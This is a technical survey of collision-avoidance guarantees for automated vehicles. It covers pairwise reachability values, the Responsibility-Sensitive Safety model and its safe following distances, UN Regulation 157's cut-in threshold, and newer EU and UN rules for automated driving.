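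Pairwise safety can fail even when all the vehicles are trying to avoid each other. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) simulates three such air taxis, which cannot fly slower than 30 m/s or turn faster than about 6° per second. Each pair starts in a state from which two cooperating aircraft could keep the required separation, yet the three together break it. Reachability researchers call such a state a *leaky corner*, and nobody has a way to find these corners without redoing the full calculation for the whole group. The simulated encounter shows that three safe pairwise values were not enough for the aircraft's pairwise filters to maintain separation, but it does not prove that every joint manoeuvre would have failed.

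### Deciding who avoids whom

For three cooperating vehicles, a rule about which vehicle avoids which is enough to restore the safety guarantee. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (Chen, Shih and Tomlin, 2016) starts from a property of pairwise values. If vehicle 1 can avoid vehicle 2 and applies its optimal control, the pair is safe whatever vehicle 2 does. Vehicle 2 therefore doesn't need to avoid vehicle 1 and can avoid another vehicle instead.

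A small optimisation program hands out these duties at every time step. In each pair, at most one vehicle may avoid the other, and each vehicle may avoid at most one other. Within those limits, the program picks the set of duties with the highest total reward. Any duty for which the pairwise value is above a threshold K has a reward of −1, so vehicles that are far apart simply head for their destinations. When all the values are below K, the rewards are:

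| | Avoids vehicle 1 | Avoids vehicle 2 | Avoids vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | – | 36 | 9 |
| Vehicle 2 | 4 | – | 25 |
| Vehicle 3 | 16 | 1 | – |

The best choice is a cycle in which vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, vehicle 2 avoids vehicle 3 and vehicle 3 avoids vehicle 1, for a total of 77. The opposite cycle has a total of 14.

Let s₁₂ be the pairwise value when vehicle 1 does the avoiding and vehicle 2 makes the worst possible moves. By the theorem, if s₁₂, s₂₃ and s₃₁ all start at zero or more, they always stay that way, and no vehicle enters another's danger zone. The values in the opposite direction, such as s₂₁, may turn negative, but this does no harm while vehicle 1 keeps avoiding vehicle 2. The fixed ranking stops the program from making vehicle 2 responsible for avoidance when it can no longer fulfil that role.

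All three vehicles have to obey the rule. In the three-car example, the middle car can move away from its left neighbour while the right neighbour moves away from the middle car, and both gaps stay at 1 m. If the right neighbour doesn't move away, nothing keeps it and the middle car apart, and they again make contact within a second. The theorem assumes that vehicles follow an agreed rule instead of assuming worst-case behaviour, which is reasonable for a fleet of drones but much less so for strangers on a road.

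The guarantee ends at three vehicles because each vehicle can be responsible for only one pair, and N vehicles form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Three vehicles form three pairs, so every pair has a vehicle responsible for it. Four vehicles form six pairs but can cover only four of them, and eight vehicles form 28 pairs but can cover only eight. The method can still work if the vehicles in the uncovered pairs happen to stay apart, but it does not ensure that they will.

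Chen and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each group size from three to eight. The vehicles started in a ring facing its centre and could steer but not change speed. In the groups of three, every vehicle reached its target without entering a danger zone, as the theorem predicts. In larger groups, the method did much better than a baseline in which each vehicle avoided the neighbour with the lowest pairwise value.

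One run with three vehicles shows how that baseline fails. Vehicles 1 and 3 avoided each other, which let 2 and 3 drift together. Then 2 and 3 avoided each other, and 1 and 3 closed in again. The vehicles kept switching this way until they were inside each other's danger zones.

A later paper, *A Hybrid Framework for Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance* (Dhinakaran, Chen and colleagues, 2017), extends the guarantee to larger groups by imposing stricter conditions. Its method adds one vehicle to any group that already has a guarantee, and was simulated with four vehicles. The added vehicle must not come into conflict with more than one member of the group until the group has resolved its own conflict. If no vehicle can safely take this role, one of them has to leave, which an aircraft can do by changing altitude, for instance, but a car in heavy traffic cannot.

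*Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (Shih and El Ghaoui, 2021) presents a method that guarantees safety for any number of vehicles, and simulates it with 15. The method sorts the vehicles into teams. Members of a team start with the same heading and then apply identical controls, so the distances between them never change and only whole teams have to avoid one another. The guarantee holds only if an operator places every vehicle at the start and steers it afterwards.

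### The boxed-in car on a simulated motorway

A car among human drivers cannot rely on any such agreement. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (Wang, Leung and Pavone, 2020) considers a robot car surrounded by other cars. If the other cars all behave as adversaries, no controller can prevent a collision, so the planner has to avoid this situation earlier, when it chooses which gap to enter.

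Their planner chooses once a second whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. It maximises

$$R_{\text{total}}=0.9\,R+0.1\,\min_j V_j$$

where R rewards speed and the leftmost lane and penalises collisions. The V term makes a low value costly well before a safety controller would step in.

But this term uses the optimistic shortcut. In the three-car example, the minimum is +1 m with one neighbour 1 m away, and it stays at +1 m when a second neighbour is added on the other side. The term so has the same value whether the car has an open lane beside it or no way out. It can keep the car out of such traps only indirectly, by favouring distance from every other car.

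The safety controller runs 50 times a second and extends the constrained tracking that Leung and colleagues used on X1. Each neighbour k whose pairwise value has reached the buffer gets its own constraint and slack variable η<sub>k</sub>, and the controller penalises only the largest η<sub>k</sub>. If one control satisfies every constraint, no pairwise value needs to fall. If none does, minimising the largest slack tends to spread the violation equally among the threatening cars.

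If the middle car in the example moves right at speed u, the left gap changes at u − 1 metres per second and the right gap at −u − 1. The shortfalls are at least 1 − u and 1 + u, and the larger is smallest when u = 0. The car therefore stays still, and both gaps close at the same rate. When the gaps are equal, this is the best it can do, because it delays contact for the full second.

With 1.5 m on the left and 0.5 m on the right, equal sharing works less well. If both constraints are active, the car again stays put and the right neighbour reaches it after half a second. Drifting left at 0.5 m/s would delay contact to one second. The rule shares out the rate at which V falls but ignores how much margin remains on each side. Wang and colleagues propose a different refinement for future work, weighting each neighbour by how likely it is to act as an adversary.

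They tested the system on a simulated motorway with 100 other cars, which followed standard models of car-following and lane-changing. Each combination of planner and controller drove 20 episodes of 30 seconds. They designed the reward to encourage the robot car to weave through dense traffic at up to 30 m/s. They built the boundary function from the safe distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a driving standard that rests partly on an argument about a surrounded car, so V was not itself a distance. A negative value can therefore mean that two cars are too close for their speeds, even if they haven't touched.

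The main safety measure was time to collision, the time until two cars would touch if both kept their present speed. The group also compared its controller with a rule-based one that applies the responses prescribed by RSS. The controllers in this table stay as close to the plan as their constraints allow:

| Planner | Safety controller | Share of samples with at least 3 s to collision | Mean speed | Mean acceleration | Share of samples with an intervention |
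|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 0.502 | 28.1 m/s | 0.39 m/s² | – |
| Plain | Based on V | 0.999 | 21.0 m/s | 3.47 m/s² | 63.2% |
| Plain | Based on RSS | 0.997 | 21.1 m/s | 2.60 m/s² | 67.2% |
| With V term | None | 0.956 | 22.6 m/s | 0.42 m/s² | – |
| With V term | Based on V | 0.999 | 22.0 m/s | 1.15 m/s² | 18.1% |
| With V term | Based on RSS | 0.996 | 20.3 m/s | 2.79 m/s² | 57.5% |

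Each row covers ten minutes of driving. The plain planner alone spent about five of those minutes less than three seconds from a collision. The V term cut this to about 26 seconds, and adding the safety controller cut it to less than one second. Mean speed fell from 28.1 to 22.0 m/s, and nearly all of that drop came with the V term.

The V-based controller also reached 0.999 with the plain planner, but it intervened in 63% of samples. Adding the V term to the planner reduced this to 18% and cut the car's mean acceleration to a third. The main benefit of combining the two was therefore a smoother drive with fewer interventions.

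The comparison with RSS also depends on the planner. RSS limits the acceleration along the road and across it separately, while the V constraint lets the car trade steering against braking. When the planner included the V term, time to collision was above 13.9 seconds in 90% of samples with the RSS controller, against 9.6 seconds with the V-based one. But under RSS the car drove 1.7 m/s slower, accelerated more than twice as hard and needed three times as many interventions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the planner and controller conflicted because they defined safety differently. The results with the plain planner fit this explanation, because there the RSS controller matched the V-based one for speed and was gentler. The V-based controller's advantage seems to come more from sharing V with the planner than from being generally better than rules.

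None of these figures measures how often the car was boxed in. Three cars abreast at the same speed have an infinite time to collision, however narrow the gaps between them. The test covered ordinary dense traffic, without adversarial drivers. The boxed-in case appears only in an illustrative scene, where the plain planner squeezes between two cars on its left and the planner with the V term moves into the right lane to avoid being boxed in.

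### Guarantees for groups in 2025 and 2026

In their work on air taxis, Choi and colleagues give a sufficient condition for staying out of leaky corners. This cautious condition may also rule out some safe states. They compute two values for each pair, one for a cooperative neighbour and a stricter one for the worst that neighbour could do. An aircraft can stay clear of all its neighbours if every cooperative value is safe and at most one neighbour fails the worst-case test. The aircraft coordinates with that neighbour, and the others avoid the aircraft on their own.

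This guarantee is certain, but it requires every neighbour to cooperate and covers only one aircraft's encounters. Two of that aircraft's neighbours may still conflict with each other. Choi and colleagues therefore offer no formal guarantee for a whole group and instead train the aircraft's planner to avoid crowding. Training penalises the planner when more than one approaching neighbour is within a conflict range, which is about 1.4 km for a required separation of 670 m. A car in dense traffic could rarely avoid having more than one neighbour within the equivalent range.

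In simulations with eight small drones, which can stop, the method produced no breaches of the required separation, while two other methods had breaches in about 9% of the recorded data. The air taxis, which cannot stop, still had a few breaches, at a rate of 0.021% where eight routes merged and 0.056% where two streams crossed. At the crossing, a planner trained without safety information had almost the same rate, 0.058%, but its journeys took about 50% longer.

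Kim and colleagues learned a joint V for three robot cars instead of taking the pairwise shortcut. Its probabilistic guarantee requires all three cars to cooperate. On real robots, they compared a controller based on this joint V with a pairwise controller, in which each robot avoided its nearest neighbour and assumed the neighbour would help. They ran each controller for five minutes at each of three levels of caution.

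At the least cautious level, the robots had nine collisions and reached 153 goals under the joint controller, compared with 11 collisions and 122 goals under the pairwise one. Four of the joint controller's nine collisions happened within the range of positions covered in training, as did all 11 of the pairwise controller's. At each of the two more cautious levels, the pairwise controller had one fewer collision, but the joint controller reached 1.4 and 2.3 times as many goals. The collision counts are too small to settle which controller is safer. The difference in goals is clearer, and it suggests that the pairwise controller made many detours that the group did not need.

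*A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the probability of collision in larger groups. For each pair, its method limits the probability that the time to collision drops below a critical value during a mission. The probability of any collision in the group is then at most the sum of these limits over all pairs. If the limit is 1% per pair, the bound is 3% for three vehicles and 45% for ten. For 15 vehicles, which form 105 pairs, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the probability.

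The theorem also assumes that a joint control satisfies every pairwise constraint at once, so all the vehicles have to follow it. A car between two hostile neighbours cannot satisfy both constraints through its own control alone. The hardest simulation by Barthel Sorensen and colleagues has the same difficulty. An aircraft with a top speed of 0.5 km/s flees from five pursuers that can reach 0.75 km/s, and they expect it to violate the constraint almost all the time. With the new filter, the aircraft had 3.7 collisions per 100 seconds, compared with 16.2 for a filter based on distance, but the probability bound does not apply to this chase.

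## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the surrounded car: guarantees under reasonable assumptions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the driving standard that Wang and colleagues compared with their own controller, starts from the same example of a boxed-in car. It comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that no automated car can be guaranteed to stay out of collisions on a busy road. They propose a narrower guarantee, that the car will never cause one.

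### The argument from the surrounded car

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. To show that a car cannot always meet this standard, they draw one on a motorway surrounded by others ahead, behind and on both sides, which can drive into it whatever it does. They also reject a ban on entering such positions, because every motorway with more than two lanes leads to them and a ban "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

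This is correct as a statement about the worst case. One pattern of behaviour by the neighbouring cars that ends in contact is enough to show it, and the three-car example in the previous section gives one. Even a car in the parking lot is not absolutely safe by this definition, since someone can drive into it.

The argument rules out guarantees only over an unlimited horizon, and shorter ones are possible. If the middle car has 3 m on each side and nobody can move sideways faster than 1 m/s, it can stay clear of both neighbours for three seconds by holding its position. The argument also doesn't show how often drivers behave so badly, and it applies only to obstacles that can chase the car. A car can have an absolute guarantee against a wall or a broken-down lorry, and in the Stanford model it could have one against a single hostile car of equal ability that starts far enough away.

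The drawing does rule out a guarantee that covers a whole drive on a busy road and anything other road users might do. Engineers can weaken such a guarantee in several ways, such as by only limiting the probability of a collision or the force of the contact. RSS weakens it by limiting which behaviour by other road users it has to cover.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a proof of safety because they think test driving can't provide the evidence. They put human driving at about one fatal accident per million hours and expect society to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. That is one per billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Even driving that far without a fatal accident would be weak evidence, because a system that has an accident with probability p in each hour has about a 37% chance of driving 1/p hours without one (their lemma gives a cautious lower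 bound of 13.5%). Changing a single line of the planning software would also mean starting the test again.

### Assumptions in place of the worst case

RSS is based on the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who prepared for everything that other cars can physically do could never set off, so drivers assume limits on how badly others will behave. Over the years, courts clarify which of these assumptions are reasonable, and RSS expresses them as numbers.

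The five rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety are familiar from driving lessons: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another. The formal version has to match how people understand the law, and engineers have to be able to prove that a car obeys it. It must also allow reasonably brisk driving, because in most countries a car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would block traffic.

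In terms of the safety value function, RSS still takes the worst case, but over a smaller set of actions by other road users. In the earlier example of two cars 3 m apart at 20 m/s, lowering the front car's assumed maximum braking from 10 to 9 m/s² raises V from −2 m to +0.2 m.

### The safe following distance

The basic case is a single lane with a rear car at speed v<sub>r</sub> and a front car at speed v<sub>f</sub>. The front car suddenly brakes at up to b<sub>f</sub>, the hardest braking that the rules assume. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react and may even be accelerating at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b<sub>r</sub> or harder until it stops. The smallest gap from which this never ends in contact is

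$$d_{\min}=\left[\,v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 3 m/s², b<sub>r</sub> = 4 m/s² and b<sub>f</sub> = 8 m/s²:

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v<sub>r</sub>ρ | Travel at the original speed during the response time | 30.0 m |
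| ½aρ² | Extra travel if the rear car is accelerating | 1.5 m |
| (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)²/(2b<sub>r</sub>) | Braking distance from the new speed of 33 m/s | 136.1 m |
| −v<sub>f</sub>²/(2b<sub>f</sub>) | Stopping distance of the front car, which adds room | −56.3 m |
| d<sub>min</sub> | Safe distance | 111.4 m |

The formula considers only the start and end of the manoeuvre, which is enough because b<sub>r</sub> is smaller than b<sub>f</sub>. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the final stop, so d − d<sub>min</sub> is V for a rear car that reacts late and brakes gently. The safe distance is the initial gap at which this V is zero.

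A gap of 111 m is 3.7 seconds of travel, much more than most drivers leave. Other assumptions give very different distances at the same speed:

| Assumptions | Safe distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 111 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 123 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 168 m |
| Both cars brake half as hard, as on a slippery road | 191 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² | 42 m |

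With cars 4.5 m long and gaps of 111 m, a lane carries about 930 cars an hour, roughly half as many as a busy motorway lane. With gaps of 42 m, it carries more than 2,300. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high b<sub>f</sub> covers more of what real cars can do but makes the car extremely defensive. In the limit, it has to treat every car ahead as stationary. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads and for automated cars, which usually react faster than people and can brake more effectively.

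### The proper response and the proof

In RSS, a situation is *dangerous* when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. From that moment, the rear car must make a *proper response*. For the first ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b<sub>r</sub> or harder until the distance is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must stay stopped. The only requirement on the front car is that it must not brake harder than b<sub>f</sub>.

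The proof that no collision occurs divides the drive into safe and dangerous periods and works through them in order. The rules allow the rear car to move off only at a safe distance, so the drive begins with a safe period. The cars cannot collide during a safe period, since the gap must fall below d<sub>min</sub> before it can reach zero. When a dangerous period begins, the gap is exactly d<sub>min</sub>, which by definition is enough for the proper response to prevent a collision even if the front car brakes at the limit. The period therefore ends without contact, either because the distance is safe again or because the rear car has stopped. If it has stopped, it waits for a safe distance before moving off, and the argument repeats.

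The same reasoning explains why V does not fall under optimal control, but the RSS proof uses a four-parameter formula instead of a numerical solution, so it needs no grid or neural network. However, the proof assumes that every dangerous period begins with the gap at d<sub>min</sub>. If a driver cuts in and halves the gap, the period begins with the gap far below d<sub>min</sub>, and the proof does not apply.

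*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) strengthens the argument with a formal model that combines the cars' continuous motion with the controller's discrete decisions. It proves that no collisions occur under any controller that stays within the RSS limits, however its software works. The paper also derives monitors that check during a drive whether the proof applies to the current situation. Engineers can use the same monitors in simulation to measure how close a test came to the limits.

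### Sideways movement and several neighbours

Cars always sway a little in their lanes, so the sideways rule includes a small allowance μ. The rule assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until they no longer approach. The distance is safe if at least μ remains. With a response time of half a second, and 1 m/s² for both the acceleration and the braking, each car moves 25 cm sideways, so a gap of 1 m shrinks to 50 cm.

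Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it, so RSS counts a situation as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close along the road, so if one drifts too close to the other, both must stop moving sideways towards each other. Cars in the same lane are already too close across the road, so if the gap between them becomes too short, the rear car must brake.

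This also determines who is responsible for a reckless cut-in. Suppose a driver moves into the lane 50 m ahead of a car whose safe distance is 111 m. The cars are already too close lengthwise before the manoeuvre begins, so the driver cutting in has a duty to stop moving across, and the car behind has not broken any rule.

Pairwise values failed for the boxed-in car because they required swerves in opposite directions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the duties in RSS so that this can't happen on a road with parallel lanes. Each duty either limits the car's acceleration or requires it to stop moving sideways, and a car that obeys the strictest duty obeys them all. If all three cars in the example comply, each only has to stop moving sideways, and checking the cars in pairs is enough.

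The paper shows how easily a well-meant extra rule could prevent engineers from considering each pair of vehicles separately. For example, a car might also be required to speed up a little when another vehicle approached fast from behind. If the vehicle ahead braked at the same moment, the car would have to accelerate and brake at once, and engineers would again need to consider all the vehicles together. Similar contradictions arise where roads merge or cross at an angle, because a car that keeps straight relative to one route moves sideways relative to the other. The paper introduces separate definitions for these places, based on right of way.

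### When the numbers do not match the road

The most practical objection, which Koopman, Osyk and Weast examine in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), is that nobody knows the right parameters at a given moment. To apply the formula, a car needs information about its own condition, the vehicle ahead, the shape of the road and the surroundings, and all of these vary. Some of the criticism is internal, since Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye.

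The worked example shows how much a wrong assumption about braking can matter. The rear car keeps the prescribed distance of 111 m, assuming that it can brake at 4 m/s², but the road is slippery and allows only 3 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car accelerates during its response time, the rear car hits the stationary front car at 16.5 m/s, about 59 km/h. If the rear car can brake at 4 m/s² but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the impact speed is 9.5 m/s. In both cases the rear car kept the prescribed distance and braked as hard as it could or as the rules required.

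If an engineer assumed the worst grip everywhere, the car would drive on dry asphalt as if it were on ice. Koopman and colleagues find it hard to ensure safety in varying conditions while leaving the car enough freedom to drive. They divide the car's operating conditions into small sets, each with its own fixed parameters, instead of feeding probability distributions through the formula. The remaining uncertainty is the probability that the chosen set includes the real conditions, which is easier to reason about. However, the proof still doesn't cover a car that selects its settings for a wet road and meets a patch of ice.

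Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can reply that every guarantee, including one based on V, depends on some model of the road, and that they at least state the assumptions of RSS where a regulator can inspect them. Their proof covers only the car's decisions. They address perception errors separately, with redundant sensor systems that engineers can test on recorded data. The run-time monitors in *Slow Down, Move Over* also help, but detecting a broken assumption does not restore the lost braking distance.

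### Blame and harm

A compliant car can be in a collision even with perfect parameters. If both neighbours of the surrounded car keep moving inwards, they hit it. RSS assigns the fault to them, but this does not protect the surrounded car's passengers.

The fifth rule addresses this by requiring an extra evasive effort. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car has to predict what will happen if that driver carries on in the same way. If braking or steering can avoid a collision, the car must do it, even if the other driver would be at fault. The manoeuvre has to stay within the normal limits on acceleration and respect the car's duties towards everyone else, so that avoiding one accident doesn't cause another.

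This answers the simplest version of the objection, but the duty applies only if some permitted manoeuvre avoids the collision entirely. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction with clear road ahead, and another car is 20 m behind it, approaching at 15 m/s without braking. The waiting car would need to accelerate at more than 5.6 m/s² to escape. If the limit is 3 m/s², no permitted manoeuvre avoids contact, so the duty does not apply. Accelerating at 3 m/s² would still reduce the closing speed at impact from 15 to 10.2 m/s and the energy of the impact by more than half.

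RSS is therefore better suited to judging whether a car drove correctly than to measuring how much harm it is involved in. The two assessments would agree if everyone followed the rules, because there would be no collisions. They can differ widely in mixed traffic, where human drivers keep gaps far shorter than 111 m.

### Choosing the assumptions: a standard and some data

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions a safety model has to make about other road users but does not set their values. For common driving situations, these include how hard the car in front may brake and how long a driver takes to respond. The standard applies to safety models in general and does not require RSS. It makes manufacturers' assumptions easier to compare, but two companies can both follow it and still keep very different distances.

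Recorded driving is one source for the missing numbers. The bibliography of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) includes a calibration of RSS on naturalistic recordings of car-following, and extensions for swerving and uncertain perception.

Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to V itself in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*. They use demonstrations of the motorway lane swap to learn which actions drivers can reasonably be expected to take in a given situation, then base the safety calculation on those actions instead of on everything a car can physically do. This addresses a problem from the Stanford tests, where even a considerate driver alongside counted as a threat.

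Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, learn how drivers share responsibility for avoiding each other. Suppose the gap between two cars may shrink at no more than 1 m/s but is shrinking at 3 m/s. The drivers must together reduce that rate by 2 m/s. An equal split would give each 1 m/s, but if recordings show that the merging driver normally does 80% of the adjusting, the shares are 1.6 and 0.4 m/s. The learned shares depend on the scene, and Cosner and colleagues use them both to control a car and to analyse unsafe driving afterwards.

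Such data show what drivers usually do, which a car should not always rely on. Ordinary recordings contain few emergency stops, so the learned range may leave out the action that causes a crash. They also contain plenty of tailgating, which most courts would not call reasonable just because it is common. If the human driver contributes less than the learned share, the two contributions no longer add up to a safe gap.

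### The cut-in threshold in UN Regulation 157

Lawmakers have also limited what an automated car must be able to handle. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane for long periods without input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions. The original version of the regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

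The general duty is that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one, which is almost word for word the fifth rule of RSS.

The regulation requires the system to avoid a collision with a car that brakes ahead in the same lane, even if that car uses its full braking performance. The system therefore cannot assume a b<sub>f</sub> below what that car can really do. At 60 km/h, it has to keep at least 26.7 m behind the car ahead. From that distance, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time behind one that brakes at 10 m/s² if it responds within about 1.4 seconds. With the parameters from the RSS example, the safe distance at this speed would be 49 m.

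The rule for cut-ins has a threshold. When another vehicle moves into the lane at a lower speed, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision satisfies

$$\text{TTC}>\frac{v}{2\cdot 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s}$$

where v is the closing speed. The clock starts when the front wheel of the intruding vehicle is 30 cm past the lane marking, and the vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or about 12 m. Below it, this particular requirement does not apply.

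Multiplying both sides by v turns the time into a distance:

$$d>\frac{v^2}{2\cdot 6}+0.35\,v$$

This is the condition $V>0$ for a car with delayed brakes, where $V=d-v\tau-v^2/(2a)$, the delay $\tau$ is 0.35 s and the deceleration $a$ is 6 m/s². The formula for stopping before a wall applies here because the regulation assumes that the intruding vehicle keeps a constant speed, so only the closing speed matters. The regulation requires the system to avoid a cut-in collision exactly when $V$ is positive for a moderately good braking system.

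A car with better brakes can avoid some collisions below the threshold:

| Closing speed | Threshold time | Threshold distance | Distance needed at 8 m/s² with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m | 1.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m | 6.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m | 25.0 m |
| 30 m/s | 2.85 s | 85.5 m | 56.3 m |

If a vehicle cuts in 10 m ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s, a car that just meets the standard hits it at 4.7 m/s, while a car that brakes at 8 m/s² without delay avoids it. The general duty still requires the second car to avoid the collision because it can do so safely. The threshold is therefore a minimum for every system, and a more capable system must still brake if that would safely avoid a collision.

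The assumption of constant speed leaves a gap in the specific rules. If a driver cuts in 15 m ahead and then brakes hard, the cut-in rule no longer applies because the vehicle did not keep its speed. The strict rule about braking vehicles doesn't apply either, because it makes an exception when the vehicle ahead has just cut into the minimum following distance. The system must still minimise the risk, but the regulation sets no numerical standard for this and states that systems might not fully achieve it in conditions other than those listed.

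RSS would assign responsibility for a cut-in differently from Regulation 157. For an automated car at 30 m/s and an intruder at 20 m/s, the safe distance in the example is 143 m, because RSS allows for the intruder braking hard. Under RSS, an intruder that cuts in closer than that is at fault, and the automated car only has to try to evade it. Regulation 157 holds the automated car to a definite standard for every such cut-in beyond 12 m at these speeds, regardless of fault.

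Negotiation as well as physics shaped the threshold. Germany presented its reasons for the cut-in requirements in February 2020, while the terms of the formula were still undecided, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The formula seems not to have changed since the present version took effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements, on matters such as data storage, electromagnetic interference and lane changes by heavy vehicles, and its summaries include no change to the formula. A 2026 British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) concerned the wording of the general duty, and the site lists a supplement on cooperation between approval authorities for a vote in March 2027.

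### Rules for fully automated cars

Rules for fully self-driving cars cover many more situations and contain fewer numbers of this kind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies in the European Union to automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in automated parking. The European Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). As adopted in 2022, it requires emergency braking or steering "to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions". The vehicle must also be free of unreasonable risk, meaning that the overall risk to its occupants and other road users may not be higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service.

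This definition counts harm regardless of blame. A car that followed RSS perfectly could fail the European test if its driving led others to hit it more often than they hit human drivers. Deaths are also rare, so a small fleet takes a long time to collect enough evidence for the comparison, which is the problem that led Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to look for a proof. The regulation calls for manufacturers to set their targets using accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology.

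In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two forms because countries belong to two different treaties. For countries that approve vehicles before sale, the rules are a draft UN Regulation, provisionally number 185. The treaty notice, dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), gives member countries six months to object, so the regulation can't be in force before the end of January 2027. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

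The other form is a Global Technical Regulation, and each country decides how to put it into its own law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft, the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations, although the text may influence them. American vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements.

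Manufacturers have to present a safety case instead, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both sets of rules depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and the monitoring of cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this benchmark as a general one and lets manufacturers explain how they apply it. They may use several methods, none of which is preferred in advance. A manufacturer could base part of its case on RSS or on V, but it would have to justify the assumptions about other drivers itself.

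The draft that Sidley quotes also includes a duty missing from RSS's evasive rule. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. The draft includes no scale for severity, so the manufacturer has to choose one.

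## Guaranteeing a harmless contact when no contact cannot be guaranteed

RSS keeps a strict guarantee by assuming limits on how badly other road users behave. Some roboticists assume almost no limits and weaken the guarantee instead. The machine may come into contact with someone, but it must have stopped or slowed enough beforehand that its own motion does no harm. Researchers have developed this approach for mobile robots and for robot arms that share a workbench with people.

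### Why absolute safety needs an endless forecast

*A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) sets out three conditions for a robot to avoid colliding with moving obstacles. Its software must account for the robot's own dynamics, such as its braking distance, and for how the obstacles will move. It must also look ahead without a time limit, because a collision can become inevitable long before it happens. *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* (Fraichard, 2014) adds that decision time is limited and that the software must consider all the obstacles together, as the boxed-in car also shows.

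His example is a robot in a rubbish compactor. Suppose a plate 10 m away closes in at 1 m/s and the robot needs 3 seconds to reach the nearest exit, so it has to set off within 7 seconds. If its software predicts only 2 seconds ahead, it detects the danger when 2 seconds remain, which is too late. If the plate is very wide and slow, getting out could take several minutes, so no fixed horizon is long enough for every situation.

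In practice, the forecast is the condition that fails. One option is to assume that every obstacle may go anywhere it can physically reach. For a pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s, this region is a circle whose radius grows by 3 m every second. The circle eventually covers the whole area, and then every path leads to a place where the pedestrian might be. The other option is a probability forecast, which spreads out until the pedestrian is almost equally unlikely to be anywhere. Engineers can use it to reduce the risk of a collision but not to rule one out. *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) concludes that nobody can guarantee absolute safety for a robot among people.

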